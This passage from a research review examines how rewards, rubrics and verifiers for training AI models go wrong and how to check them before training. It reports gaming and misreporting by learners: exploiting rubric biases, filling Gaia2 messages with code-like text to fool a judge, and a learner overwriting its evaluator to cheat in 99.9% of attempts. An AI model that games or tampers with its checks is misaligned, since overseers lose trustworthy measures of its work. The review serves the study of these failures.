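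Each bias was tested on a medical task and an instruction-following task. The learner began exploiting the bias in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It exploited features fastest when they already tended to accompany good answers, such as a friendly closing in medical advice. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps in both tasks. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because training for quality also makes the features that good answers tend to have more common.

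Because the researchers added the bonus, they knew exactly how much of the reward came from it, but they needed an outside test to find out whether the answers got worse. On IFBench, where programs check whether an answer followed its instructions, the learner scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bias. On Arena-Hard, a broader test marked by a model, the learner trained with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, slightly above its 10.3 before training. The two benchmarks test different skills, but the researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gave higher scores for the habits the learner had picked up. If so, a developer who relied on that benchmark would not have seen that the answers got worse.

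They also built an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones and guesses at a shortcut. It then counts how often the shortcut appears at steps in between to narrow down when it began. The agent detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that looked at a few samples from each step separately missed exploitation in three of the six runs.

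The researchers left out the two runs without exploitation when they tested the agent, so no one knows how often it would raise false alarms like those in the reward-code experiments.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit without rewriting them. At each training step, they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, using the same selection for every answer to a given prompt.

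Suppose one answer is a point ahead of the group's average on each of five criteria, and another is five points ahead on a single criterion. With half of the criteria dropped at random, both have an average lead of 2.5 points. But the second answer loses its whole lead half of the time, while the first does so only about 3% of the time. In general, if each criterion has a probability $f$ of being dropped and $\delta_k$ is an answer's lead on criterion $k$, the variance of its total lead is

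$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Random dropping therefore makes the reward noisier for answers that rely on one heavily weighted criterion, which should slow the learning of tricks aimed at that criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

GPT-4o-mini scored the learner's answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, scored the learner's answers to prompts from outside the training set. Without dropping, the two scores showed the usual pattern of over-optimisation. In medicine, Sonnet's score peaked at step 240 and then declined while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the largest learner (8 billion parameters).

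| | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria kept | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Sonnet's scores can be wrong too. A constant bias in its grading could not explain why its scores fell while the other judge's rose, although a growing bias against the learner's style could. The decline is clearer in the answers themselves. Late in the science run that kept all criteria, every answer ran up to the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

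Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. A developer who kept all the criteria and stopped training at the peak would have done better than one who dropped half of them and kept training, though finding the peak requires the expensive judge. The smaller gains may also be due to chance. For a 4-billion-parameter learner in medicine, dropping half of the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a repeat of the same run scored 23.1. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance. Dropping criteria also can't make up for ones the rubric was missing from the start.

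### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues' RubricArmor method checks for missing criteria before training starts. A model tries to write an answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. If the answer gets full marks, a quality judge that hasn't seen the rubric decides whether the alleged flaw is real and serious. If it is, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

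The researchers measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the higher score to the answer known to be better in a pair. Random guessing would score 50%. Across nine sets of pairs, the model's first-draft rubrics scored 70.1%, the best competing method 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacking model only described possible flaws and didn't write an answer containing them, the score was 71.7%.

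This measure doesn't rely on a model's opinion of quality. On JudgeBench, one of the sources of pairs, the better answer is the objectively correct one. The researchers also marked the same rubrics with different judges, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds of error on JudgeBench:

| | GPT-4.1 mini as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| First-draft rubrics | 62.1% | 73.2% |
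| After RubricArmor | 73.6% | 79.9% |

Improving the judge helped about as much as improving the rubric, and improving both helped most. The effects overlap, partly because RubricArmor includes the necessary facts in its criteria, so the judge needs less knowledge of its own.

The evidence that better rubrics train better learners is less secure. The researchers trained three small models and tested each on five measures, and RubricArmor came first in 13 of the 15 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares a learner's answers with another model's and can correct for length, the weakest learner won 15.6% of comparisons before training, 18.2% after training on first drafts and 24.3% after training on RubricArmor's rubrics. For the strongest learner, the figures were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%. GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons and GPT-4.1 mini had judged the training, so learning to satisfy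 a preference that the two share would count as an improvement. Correcting for length removes only the most obvious such preference, the one for longer answers.

### Why use rubrics at all?

Rubrics make it possible to train models on tasks with no checkable answer, and this training can improve performance. Qin and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which training with rubrics improved HealthBench results by up to 31% compared with a judge giving a single overall rating. Even the learner that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak judge scored higher on HealthBench after training than before.

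People can also read and change rubrics, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes as interpretable and controllable. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, found the imbalance between content and errors by sorting the criteria for 500 prompts into categories. A designer could do the same before training and add penalties for false or irrelevant material, although the study didn't test whether that would have helped.

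Reading every criterion would be difficult because the medical training set alone contained more than 300,000, at about 26 per prompt. Reviewers who sample a few hundred rubrics can find a fault that runs through the whole set, but they will probably miss a single bad criterion like the one that gave full credit for 0.0%.

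## What goes wrong when models write the tests and training environments?

For programming, mathematics and many computer tasks, developers can use a verifier instead of a rubric and a judge. The verifier runs tests or compares the learner's final answer with a known one, then returns a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers now train most open reasoning models this way, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors.

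As in rubric training, the learner usually makes several attempts at each task, and training compares them. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, training pushes its probability up or down in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, $A_i$ is 0 throughout and the learner gets nothing from the task.

Realistic tasks with reliable tests are expensive to make by hand, so models now write the whole task: the instruction, the starting files or database, the tools, a reference solution and the verifier.

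### From a task category to 4,417 tasks

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one such pipeline in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). An AI agent starts with a category, such as planning a trip. It collects relevant data from the internet, stores the data in a database and writes tools for using it, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city. It then proposes a simple task and writes two Python functions, one that solves the task and one that checks a solution. The solving function can access the database only through the tools, which ensures that the tools are enough for the task.

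If the solution fails verification, the agent changes either function until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder in stages, updating both functions each time and adding tools where necessary. DeepSeek then trained a model on the tasks and kept only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

One of these tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget rules for the second day depend on the price of the hotel. DeepSeek favours tasks like this because a valid plan is hard to find but easy to check.

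Checking is easy only after someone has decided what counts as valid. The request has one rule for hotels that cost 500 to 800 yuan and another for those that cost 200 to 500, so a 500-yuan hotel falls under both, while a hotel below 200 yuan falls under no rule. The request also sets no limit on the distance between cities, so a verifier that checked only the written conditions would accept a tour that crossed China twice in three days.

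Other pipelines use similar filters. In *ProgAgent* (2026), the author model repairs the data, tools, instruction or verifier until its own solution earns full reward. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) keeps an environment only if the reference solution passes the generated tests. *AutoGym* (2026) criticizes such systems for typically writing the task before confirming that a valid, checkable solution exists. It starts with a blueprint of the valid solutions and derives the verifier from the blueprint.

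### Paying for failure and refusing to pay for success

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive accepts a wrong answer, and a false negative rejects a right one. Suppose the task is to return the second-largest number in a list, and the learner writes this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[1]

assert second_largest([3, 1, 2]) == 2
assert second_largest([5, 9, 7]) == 7
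```

The function returns the second-smallest number instead of the second-largest, but it passes both tests because they use lists of three, where those are the same number. Adding a test that expects 1 for the list 4, 4, 1 could cause a false negative, because the task doesn't say how to treat ties and returning 4 would be just as reasonable.

Now suppose the learner makes eight attempts and only the wrong program passes. Its $A_i$ is about 2.6, so training makes the learner more likely to write it again. If three of the eight had passed, each would have got about 1.3. Training therefore reinforces an exploit especially strongly when the learner can't yet do the task and no other attempt passes. False negatives don't reinforce wrong programs in this way. If the tests reject every correct program, all eight attempts score 0 and the learner doesn't change. If they reject only some, the learner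 drifts towards the correct versions that pass.

DeepSeek's filters are much better at finding false negatives than false positives. A reference solution should pass, so if it fails, something is wrong. But if the trip verifier doesn't check for repeated restaurants, a reference plan without repeats still passes, and so does a learner's plan that repeats one. The 100-attempt filter has the same weakness, because it counts an attempt that exploits a gap in the verifier as a success. The agent also writes both functions, so it can misread its own task the same way in each.

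DeepSeek had a better way to check the verifiers for 24,667 programming tasks, because it took the problems, fixes and tests from real software projects. A model only set up the software needed to run them. DeepSeek required the real fix to make at least one failing test pass without breaking any others. Each verifier therefore had to accept the fixed code and reject the unfixed code.

Success rates are a poor substitute for such checks. On a sample of 50 of the machine-written tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model scored 12% and the best rival scored 62%. DeepSeek concludes that the tasks are challenging, but verifiers that reject good answers would also lower the scores.

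### Websites where the task is impossible

In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often model-written environments work at all. They had a model generate 500 websites for shopping, banking, health care and other purposes, with 6,842 tasks. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each. Some were cosmetic, such as a price shown as "TBD". Others made a task impossible, such as an add-to-basket button that nobody could click.

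The researchers compared six versions of the sites, four of which are in the table below. One had no repairs, one had repairs based on simple rules (such as looking for broken links), and one relied on a single GPT-4 reviewer. Their full method combined rules with four specialised GPT-4 reviewers and repeated the repairs until a search found a way to complete each task.

| Environments | Tasks that can be completed | Success rate of human testers |
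|---|---|---|
| As generated | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Rule-based repair | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One GPT-4 reviewer | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The middle column favours the full method because that method keeps repairing until it passes nearly the same test. The human testers, a more independent check, found a similarly large improvement. They also did worse after rule-based repair than before it, even though the automatic measure went up.

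Repairing the environments improved the learners trained on them. On WebShop, a separate shopping benchmark, a small learner succeeded 29.6% of the time after training on the unrepaired sites and 37.2% after training on repaired ones with a reward for finishing. Adding rewards for partial progress raised this to 43.8%. These partial rewards are almost potential-based, so the learner can't earn points by going back and forth.

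Most of the harm from these faulty, model-written environments resembles the harm from false negatives, because the learner can't earn the reward however well it acts. When Zhang and colleagues put individual defects back into repaired sites, the rarer defects that blocked a task did more damage than the common cosmetic ones, so the number of defects is a poor measure of an environment's quality.

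### An answer made of code

Gaia2, a Meta benchmark for AI assistants, provides a clear example of a false positive that grew during training. The benchmark simulates a smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that compares the assistant's actions with a correct sequence written by people. The verifier requires details such as an email's ID to match exactly, and asks a language model whether free text, such as a message, means the same as the reference.

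The team used an early version of this verifier as a reward. In search tasks, where the only action to check is the final message to the user, the model being trained began to fill its messages with strings that looked like increasingly complex code. One task asked which contact shared the most calendar events with the user. The judge accepted an answer that opened sensibly but continued with a mass of nested template commands and never named a contact.

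The team added a check on the message's style to every task. They report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking, but give no figures.

People wrote the scenarios, the reference actions and the verifier's rules, and the model only judged the text. This is therefore a judging failure, like those of the weak rubric judges, and doesn't show that models write bad tests. The case also shows that a verifier's measured accuracy can reveal little about how well it will work in training. On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99% of those the Gaia2 verifier accepted were correct, but the attempts came from models that were taking the benchmark and hadn't been trained for thousands of steps against the judge.

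### Leaky tests that did little damage

False positives don't always lead to hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026, a different Zhang from the website study) trained small code models on 250 Python problems from the benchmark MBPP. One group earned rewards for passing the original human-written tests, which average about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

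Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original, leaky tests than with the stricter ones. The leaky tests overstated the learner's ability but did not measurably reduce its performance on new problems. After 400 steps, the learner trained on the stricter tests led on new problems by only 0.20 points, and the analysis put the true gap below 0.75 points, well within the preregistered margin of 1.5.

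Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the stricter tests and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the others failed for reasons unrelated to the model being trained, including faults in the generated tests. The share of false positives didn't grow, even in longer runs of 800 steps with two other models. The models already produced the same kinds of wrong output before this training, and the tests used for reward failed to catch it.

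The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short problems, so a larger model might find more to exploit. Still, the null result shows that counting a test suite's leaks isn't enough to predict the damage.

In a follow-up experiment, Zhang tested whether two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, could tell false positives from correct programs by reading the code. The score is the probability of rating a correct program above a false positive, so guessing gives 0.5. The two models scored 0.89 and 0.79 on the small learner's programs, but only 0.62 and 0.64 on programs they had written themselves. Each did about equally badly on the other's programs, so a reviewer from a different company would not obviously have helped. This suggests that stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see, though the test couldn't rule out that models also have some extra difficulty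 seeing their own.

### Errors that a learner can trigger

Gupta and Joshi argue that the effect of a verifier's errors depends less on how many there are than on whether the learner can cause them. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

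$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, a right answer gets an average reward of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so $J$, the difference, is 0.7. In theory, learning slows in proportion to $J$, stops when $J$ is 0 and reverses when $J$ is negative. One experiment reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers $J$ to 0.2. A model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, so not every model can tolerate this many errors.

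Errors that follow a pattern can be far worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments that planted false positives in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker passed wrong answers that included the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When the trigger was beginning with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much a trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it before training.

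Gaia2's learner may have gone wrong because a message full of code could fool the judge on many search questions. Each success made the learner more likely to try the same trick on the next one. Zhang's learner did not go wrong, perhaps because the gaps in MBPP's tests differed from problem to problem. Returning the second-smallest number, for instance, helps on only one of them.

A checker that rejects correct answers in a consistent pattern can also change a model's behaviour, though usually less harmfully. One model began answering in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

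Who writes a check seems to affect which error is more common. Answer-matching rules written by people mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while judge models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. But tests written by people for real software can be too lenient. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that an attacker found wrong fixes that passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real projects. When a model wrote replacement tests, 61.9% were defective because they rejected the known correct fix.

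Together with the broken websites, this suggests that model-written tests often waste training by failing to reward success. But both figures count only failures of that kind, so they would miss a verifier that rewards incorrect answers because it doesn't check for repeated restaurants.

The evidence about training is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. This matters because one Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from random rewards, nearly as much as the 29.1 it gained from correct ones. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, and the gains mostly disappeared on a newer benchmark and with other model families. A developer therefore can't assume that generated tests are sound just because the learner's scores went up.

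### What a compiler or proof checker guarantees

A learner mostly can't trick a compiler or a proof checker, but each tool guarantees something narrower than what the designer wants. Some researchers have nonetheless claimed that verifiable rewards all but eliminate reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 survey by Srivastava and Aggarwal, which argues that a learner can't trick these tools.

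A compiler guarantees that a program follows the rules of its language, but the faulty `second_largest` function follows them all. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewarded four models just for writing code without syntax errors. Three had mixed results, with fairly small changes. The fourth, DiffuCoder, got worse on all five benchmarks and fell from 65.2% to 49.4% on one of them. A reward for passing tests also lowered that score, to 59.1%, so the training itself may account for part of the drop. But no other single reward made DiffuCoder worse on every benchmark. In this case people chose the wrong target, and the syntax checker could work perfectly without preventing the harm.

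Tests check more of the designer's intent than a compiler does, but they guarantee correct results only on the inputs they try, and only if the learner can't edit them. In one experiment in the synthesis, a learner could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It eventually cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Such reward tampering is worth preventing even when the task is unimportant, because a model that learns to cheat in training may misbehave elsewhere.

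A proof checker such as Lean gives a much stronger guarantee than a set of tests, because a proof covers every case. But the checker only guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the intended problem. For example, the statement that every number greater than 3 and less than 2 is prime has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers. An author model that accidentally reversed an inequality could produce a statement like this, and a learner would receive full reward for a trivial proof.

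An audit of five published Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 faults, 398 of them confirmed by mechanical proof. The faults included vacuously true statements, statements that nobody could prove, and loopholes in the surrounding software. The audit doesn't show that models are worse than people at writing formal statements.

A model can introduce errors when it translates a problem into a formal statement. One system in the synthesis turned answers to mathematics questions into formal statements and then tried to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, even though each had a proof that passed the checker. If the translation was at fault, a reviewer would be more likely to find the error by comparing the formal statement with the original question than by rereading the proof, which is usually much longer.

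## What can be checked in an objective before anything is trained on it?

Training a learner on an objective is the most direct way to find out what the objective rewards, but it is slow and reveals only the behaviour that one learner happened to find. Even so, most systems in which models write rewards check very little beforehand. Lee and colleagues, for instance, only made sure that each program compiled and passed validation. A designer can check much more without training anything, starting with the code alone and then using recorded behaviour, people's rankings or a second reward function.

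### Reading the code

Running a reward program on a few inputs catches crashes. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 48% of Text2Reward's programs failed to run, compared with 17% of Eureka's and 6% when the model only had to choose numbers for preset terms. A program that runs can still reward the wrong thing, so the other checks concern what the terms mean.

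One is to convert every term into the same unit. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* sets out the reward published with CARLA, an open driving simulator:

$$r = \Delta d + \frac{\Delta v}{20} - 2\,(\Delta s + \Delta o) - \frac{\Delta c}{50{,}000}$$

Here $\Delta d$ is progress in metres and $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in kilometres per hour. $\Delta s$ and $\Delta o$ are the changes in how much of the car is on the pavement and in the wrong lane, and $\Delta c$ is the change in collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1. A metre of progress earns 1 point, so the penalty for moving fully into the wrong lane cancels 2 metres of progress, and the penalty for wrecking the car cancels 0.02 millimetres.

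A reviewer can check the sign of a term by calculating it for a range of inputs and seeing whether it rises or falls. This would have exposed the backwards penalty in Eureka's reward for the robot hand. Another simple test, which the same reward would have failed, is to describe one orientation in two equivalent ways and see whether the reward changes.

Each term also needs a maximum that good behaviour can reach. GPT-5's term for standing upright, which confused a robot's pelvis with the whole robot, would have failed this check.

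Reward terms that apply on every step need to be summed over time. A term of $c$ per step has a discounted total of up to $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The DoorKey bonus of 0.02 per step can therefore add up to 2, twice the reward for the goal.

A script can list every input the program reads and compare the list with the simulator's documentation. This will find variables the model invented, but not real variables that are used incorrectly.

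These checks need only the code, its documentation and the discount factor. They are much better at finding faults in individual terms than at predicting how a learner will behave when trained on all of them together.

### Eight checks from self-driving cars

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks for rewards, and the researchers tried them out on published work by people. Failing any of the first four means that something is wrong with the reward:

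- It pays for a style of driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, with no assurance that this is safe to reward.
- It ranks two journeys differently from how nearly everyone would.
- It accepts more risk than people would.
- It encourages a bad habit that trained policies have shown. (This is the only check that needs a trained policy.)

The other four are warning signs. The reward may leave out an outcome that matters, such as passengers' comfort, or count one outcome twice, as when penalties for collisions and for repair costs both cover damage to the car. The designers may have tuned the reward by trial and error to suit one learner. The task description may also be incomplete, as it was in nine of the ten papers the researchers examined most closely.

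The second check takes a few lines of arithmetic. Under the CARLA reward, a car that drives well for half of a one-kilometre route and then crashes earns 500 points for distance and 3 for reaching 60 kilometres per hour. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the crash, which leaves about 501. A car that stays parked gets 0, and one that completes the route gets 1,003. These totals ignore discounting. The reward therefore ranks a drive that is certain to end in a crash above staying parked. Seven of the nine published rewards for which the researchers could do this sum had the same ranking.

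The third check is to work out how much crash risk a reward allows. One of the two rewards that passed the second check gives −31 for a successful drive, −120 for staying parked and −516 for a crash. Driving and staying parked score equally on average when 96% of drives succeed. The drives in that study were only 40 metres long, so this means one crash per kilometre. This was the strictest of the nine rewards, yet driving would still score as well as staying parked for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

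Fixing this takes a very large penalty. If the designer of the CARLA reward would accept one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty for a crash should be about 100 million points, enough to cancel out 100,000 successful drives worth 1,003 points each. One objection is that a learner that still drives badly would respond to such a penalty by never moving. The researchers suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty from a small value to its proper level during training.

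### Do successes outscore failures?

A designer who has recordings of good and bad behaviour can run a reward program on them and check whether the good ones score higher. CARD, Sun and colleagues' method, automates this check. It keeps the attempts from earlier training runs and labels each as a success or a failure. When the model that writes the reward program revises it, CARD scores the old attempts with the new version. If successes don't outscore failures often enough (the threshold was 0.8), CARD skips training and sends the model details of a pair of attempts.

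In a door-unlocking task, the first revision made no difference. For the second, the model received this feedback and added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose significantly. On 12 robot-arm tasks, CARD matched or beat the other methods, including Eureka, while its author model read and wrote about 2% as much text. Most of that reduction came from writing one program at a time instead of 16. The first round cannot use the test because there are no recordings yet.

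CARD's version of the test can pass a faulty reward because it compares the average reward per step, whereas a learner maximises the total. Sun and colleagues chose the average because failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones and could collect more reward just by lasting longer. But a learner can raise its total in the same way. In the DoorKey example, reaching the goal in 30 steps earned about 1.2, or 0.04 per step, while walking forward until time ran out earned 2.0, or 0.003 per step. The success has the higher average, so the faulty reward passes, although comparing the totals would have revealed the fault.

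Rubrics and tests can be checked in the same way. DeepSeek, for example, required each of its programming verifiers to reject the original faulty code and accept the real fix.

### How closely does a reward match people's rankings?

Dividing behaviour into successes and failures leaves out a lot, because some failures are much worse than others. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, start from a person's ranking and measure how well a reward reproduces it. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

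$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that are in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

The table applies it to four kinds of driving. One is a gamble, in which the car arrives on 90% of its drives and crashes on the other 10%. The first column of returns comes from an example by Muslimani and colleagues, and the second follows from the CARLA reward.

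| Behaviour | Person's ranking | Return in the example | Return under CARLA's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely | 1 | 10 | 1,003 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrives 90% of the time, otherwise crashes | 3 | 4 | 953 |
| Crashes | 4 | −50 | 501 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The example reward orders five correctly and reverses one, ranking the gamble above staying parked, so its coefficient is $(5-1)/6$, or 0.67. CARLA's reward reverses that pair too, and also ranks a guaranteed crash above staying parked. With four pairs right and two wrong, its coefficient is 0.33.

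The coefficient gives every pair the same weight. Swapping the last two places in the person's ranking would lower it as much as ranking the parked car above the one that arrives safely, so a designer also needs to see which pairs are wrong. The behaviours should also start from the same situation, because otherwise potential-based shaping, which doesn't change the best policy, can change the coefficient.

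Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people with reinforcement learning experience, who chose the better of two reward functions for a small version of Singh and colleagues' world of food and water. Given only the functions, participants chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than guessing. With the coefficient, they were right 93% of the time. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%.

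The first of these figures is a reason for caution about relying on code review, even for short reward functions in a simple world. The improvement probably overstates how much the coefficient would help in practice, because the researchers had no human expert rank the recordings and instead generated the ranking from the same measure that decided which rewards were better. A real expert would make mistakes and need time to rank the recordings.

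The number of comparisons also matters. In the food-and-water world, 12 recordings gave almost the same coefficients as 1,200. But *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which applied the coefficient to a racing game, found that it reliably predicted preferences between trained agents only once the set of comparisons was large enough. The study's design runs collected 10 comparisons per round for at most four rounds, so the coefficient was unlikely to have helped much in those runs.

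### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer can also compare the whole reward function with one they trust. Comparing the numbers directly doesn't work, because two functions can give very different numbers and still reward the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a distance called EPIC.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. Leaving out actions for simplicity, let $m(s)$ be the average reward for a move from state $s$ to a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over all states. The adjusted reward is

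$$C(s, s') = R(s, s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen. One reward pays 1 for entering the kitchen. The other charges 2 for entering and pays 3 for leaving. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the adjustment gives:

| Move | First reward | Second reward | Either reward, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Enter the kitchen | 1 | −2 | 0.25 |
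| Leave the kitchen | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both rewards give 1 for each round trip, and they are identical after the adjustment, although the originals have a correlation of −0.73. Some of the negative correlations between Eureka's rewards and human ones might also be due only to shaping, which that comparison didn't remove.

The second step is to take a large sample of moves and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

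$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

It ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposites. A rough estimate can take seconds.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions can reveal a difference that would not show up in a training run. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grid worlds, two rewards had the same best policy as long as the robot always moved in the intended direction. If the floor was slippery, the best policy under one of them took a detour away from a cliff. Training on a non-slippery floor would have made the rewards look the same, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27.

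Because EPIC doesn't account for how the environment works, it can also count differences between rewards that never matter. Suppose pressing a button opens one of two doors with equal probability. One reward gives 10 for the left door and nothing for the right, and another gives 5 for either. Every policy has the same expected reward under both, but EPIC may still measure them as different.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of distances that take the environment into account. A STARC distance removes shaping and any differences that average out as those between the doors do. It then divides each reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the results are. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

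STARC also limits the regret, meaning how much true return the learner loses by following the wrong reward. If the proxy ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \left(\max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi)\right) d$$

where $J$ is the true return, $d$ is the distance and $U$ is a constant. A similar formula gives a lower limit for the worst case, so a large distance means that some change of policy would look fine to the learner and do real harm. Geometrically, a STARC distance is closely related to the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which is the angle that designers need to know for Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

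In small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. The distance is harder to calculate in larger environments because it has to be estimated from samples. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for completely opposite rewards was 1.71. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but a designer couldn't have used them to decide whether a reward was safe.

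### Where could a trusted reward come from?

A designer can't directly measure how far a candidate reward is from the true one, because the true one is usually unwritten. Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of human judgements once, training a reference reward on it, and comparing candidates with that reference. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.1 of the reference, then the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward, but someone still has to establish that the reference is within 0.05.

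A benchmark's own reward is easier to get, but it may be no better than the candidate. Hopping backwards scores well under HumanoidBench's official walking reward, so a candidate at zero distance from that reward would have the same flaw.

Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing many candidates with each other, since a result that several methods reach independently is more likely to be right. That argument is much weaker when one model wrote all the candidates, because they can closely match each other and still share the same mistake.

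### Low error, bad behaviour

The strongest objection to all these measurements is that they depend on the data. A reward can be almost perfect on the data and still train a terrible policy, because training pushes the policy toward whatever behavior earns the most reward, including behavior that is rewarded by mistake.

Gleave and colleagues built a reward called "Mirage" to demonstrate this. The learner is in a maze and has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, across the wall from the learner, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with two rewards that a neural network had learned. The middle columns give each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, first on data from random movement and then on a mix of random and expert movement.

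| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Mirage looked like the best of the three imitations on the random data, because random movement rarely reached the bad spot. It looked even better on data from an expert alone, at less than 0.0001, and the fault showed up only on the mixed data.

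Suppose a reward function gives 10 points too many in one state, and that state appears once in every 100,000 recorded steps. The average error in the recorded data is 0.0001 points per step, but a policy that learns to spend half its time in that state gets an average of 5 undeserved points per step.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a guarantee returns if the data covers what the trained policies do. Let $K$ be a number such that the data contains every move at least $1/K$ as often as the best policies for the two rewards make it. The regret is then at most

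$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

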